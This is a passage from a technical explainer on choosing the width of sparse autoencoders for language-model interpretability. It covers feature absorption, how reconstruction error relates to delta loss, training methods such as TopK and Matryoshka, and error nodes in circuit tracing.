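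Gao and colleagues had viewed width more favourably. In GPT-2 small, they found that larger dictionaries generally had single latents that better matched 61 labelled classification tasks. Their latents were also generally easier to explain by short token patterns, and each affected fewer output tokens. These results are compatible with more absorption, because the best latent for a concept can match it more closely on average and still have arbitrary gaps.

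These results don't show how the width needed for good latents grows with the size of the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues found consistent reconstruction trends in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, but the scores that rely on labelled concepts followed quite different patterns. They think the smaller model represents those concepts only weakly, in which case missing them isn't a flaw in its autoencoder.

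### Choosing a width for reconstruction

For one model, one layer and one training method, a target for normalized error does work as a target for delta loss. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant and only the width changing, delta loss followed a clean power law in the error:

D = c·L^p

A researcher who has measured c and p at a few widths can convert the largest acceptable delta loss, D, into a target error, T = (D/c)^(1/p), and then use T in the earlier formula to calculate how many latents are needed. If the error has a floor at that k, delta loss also has one.

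Engels and colleagues offer some support from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much this lowered the model's loss. Each part affected the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps slightly more harmful. Extra width at this layer mainly reduces the linear part, so it should improve the model's predictions at least as much as it reduces the reconstruction error.

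The relationship between reconstruction error and delta loss depends on the training method. At an average of 128 active latents, TopK autoencoders had a lower delta loss than other designs with the same error. Extra training can also reduce delta loss without adding latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports a significant reduction from a short period of fine-tuning that directly minimizes the KL divergence of the model's predictions. An autoencoder that misses a delta-loss target might therefore meet it after fine-tuning at the same width.

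A sparse autoencoder with low average error can still miss something important for a particular task. When researchers trace how a model produces an answer through the autoencoder's latents, they add an "error node" to represent whatever the autoencoder missed. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, this node is often among the biggest contributors to the result. Choosing a width that meets an average error target therefore doesn't ensure that the autoencoder accurately reconstructs the few activations under study.

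Choosing the autoencoder design that needs the fewest latents to reach a given error can also lead to worse latents. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK at the same width and sparsity, so they would need more latents to reach the same error. But they had less absorption, which increased only slightly as they got wider. For a monitor that must detect every instance of a concept, a Matryoshka autoencoder with somewhat higher error would probably be the better choice.
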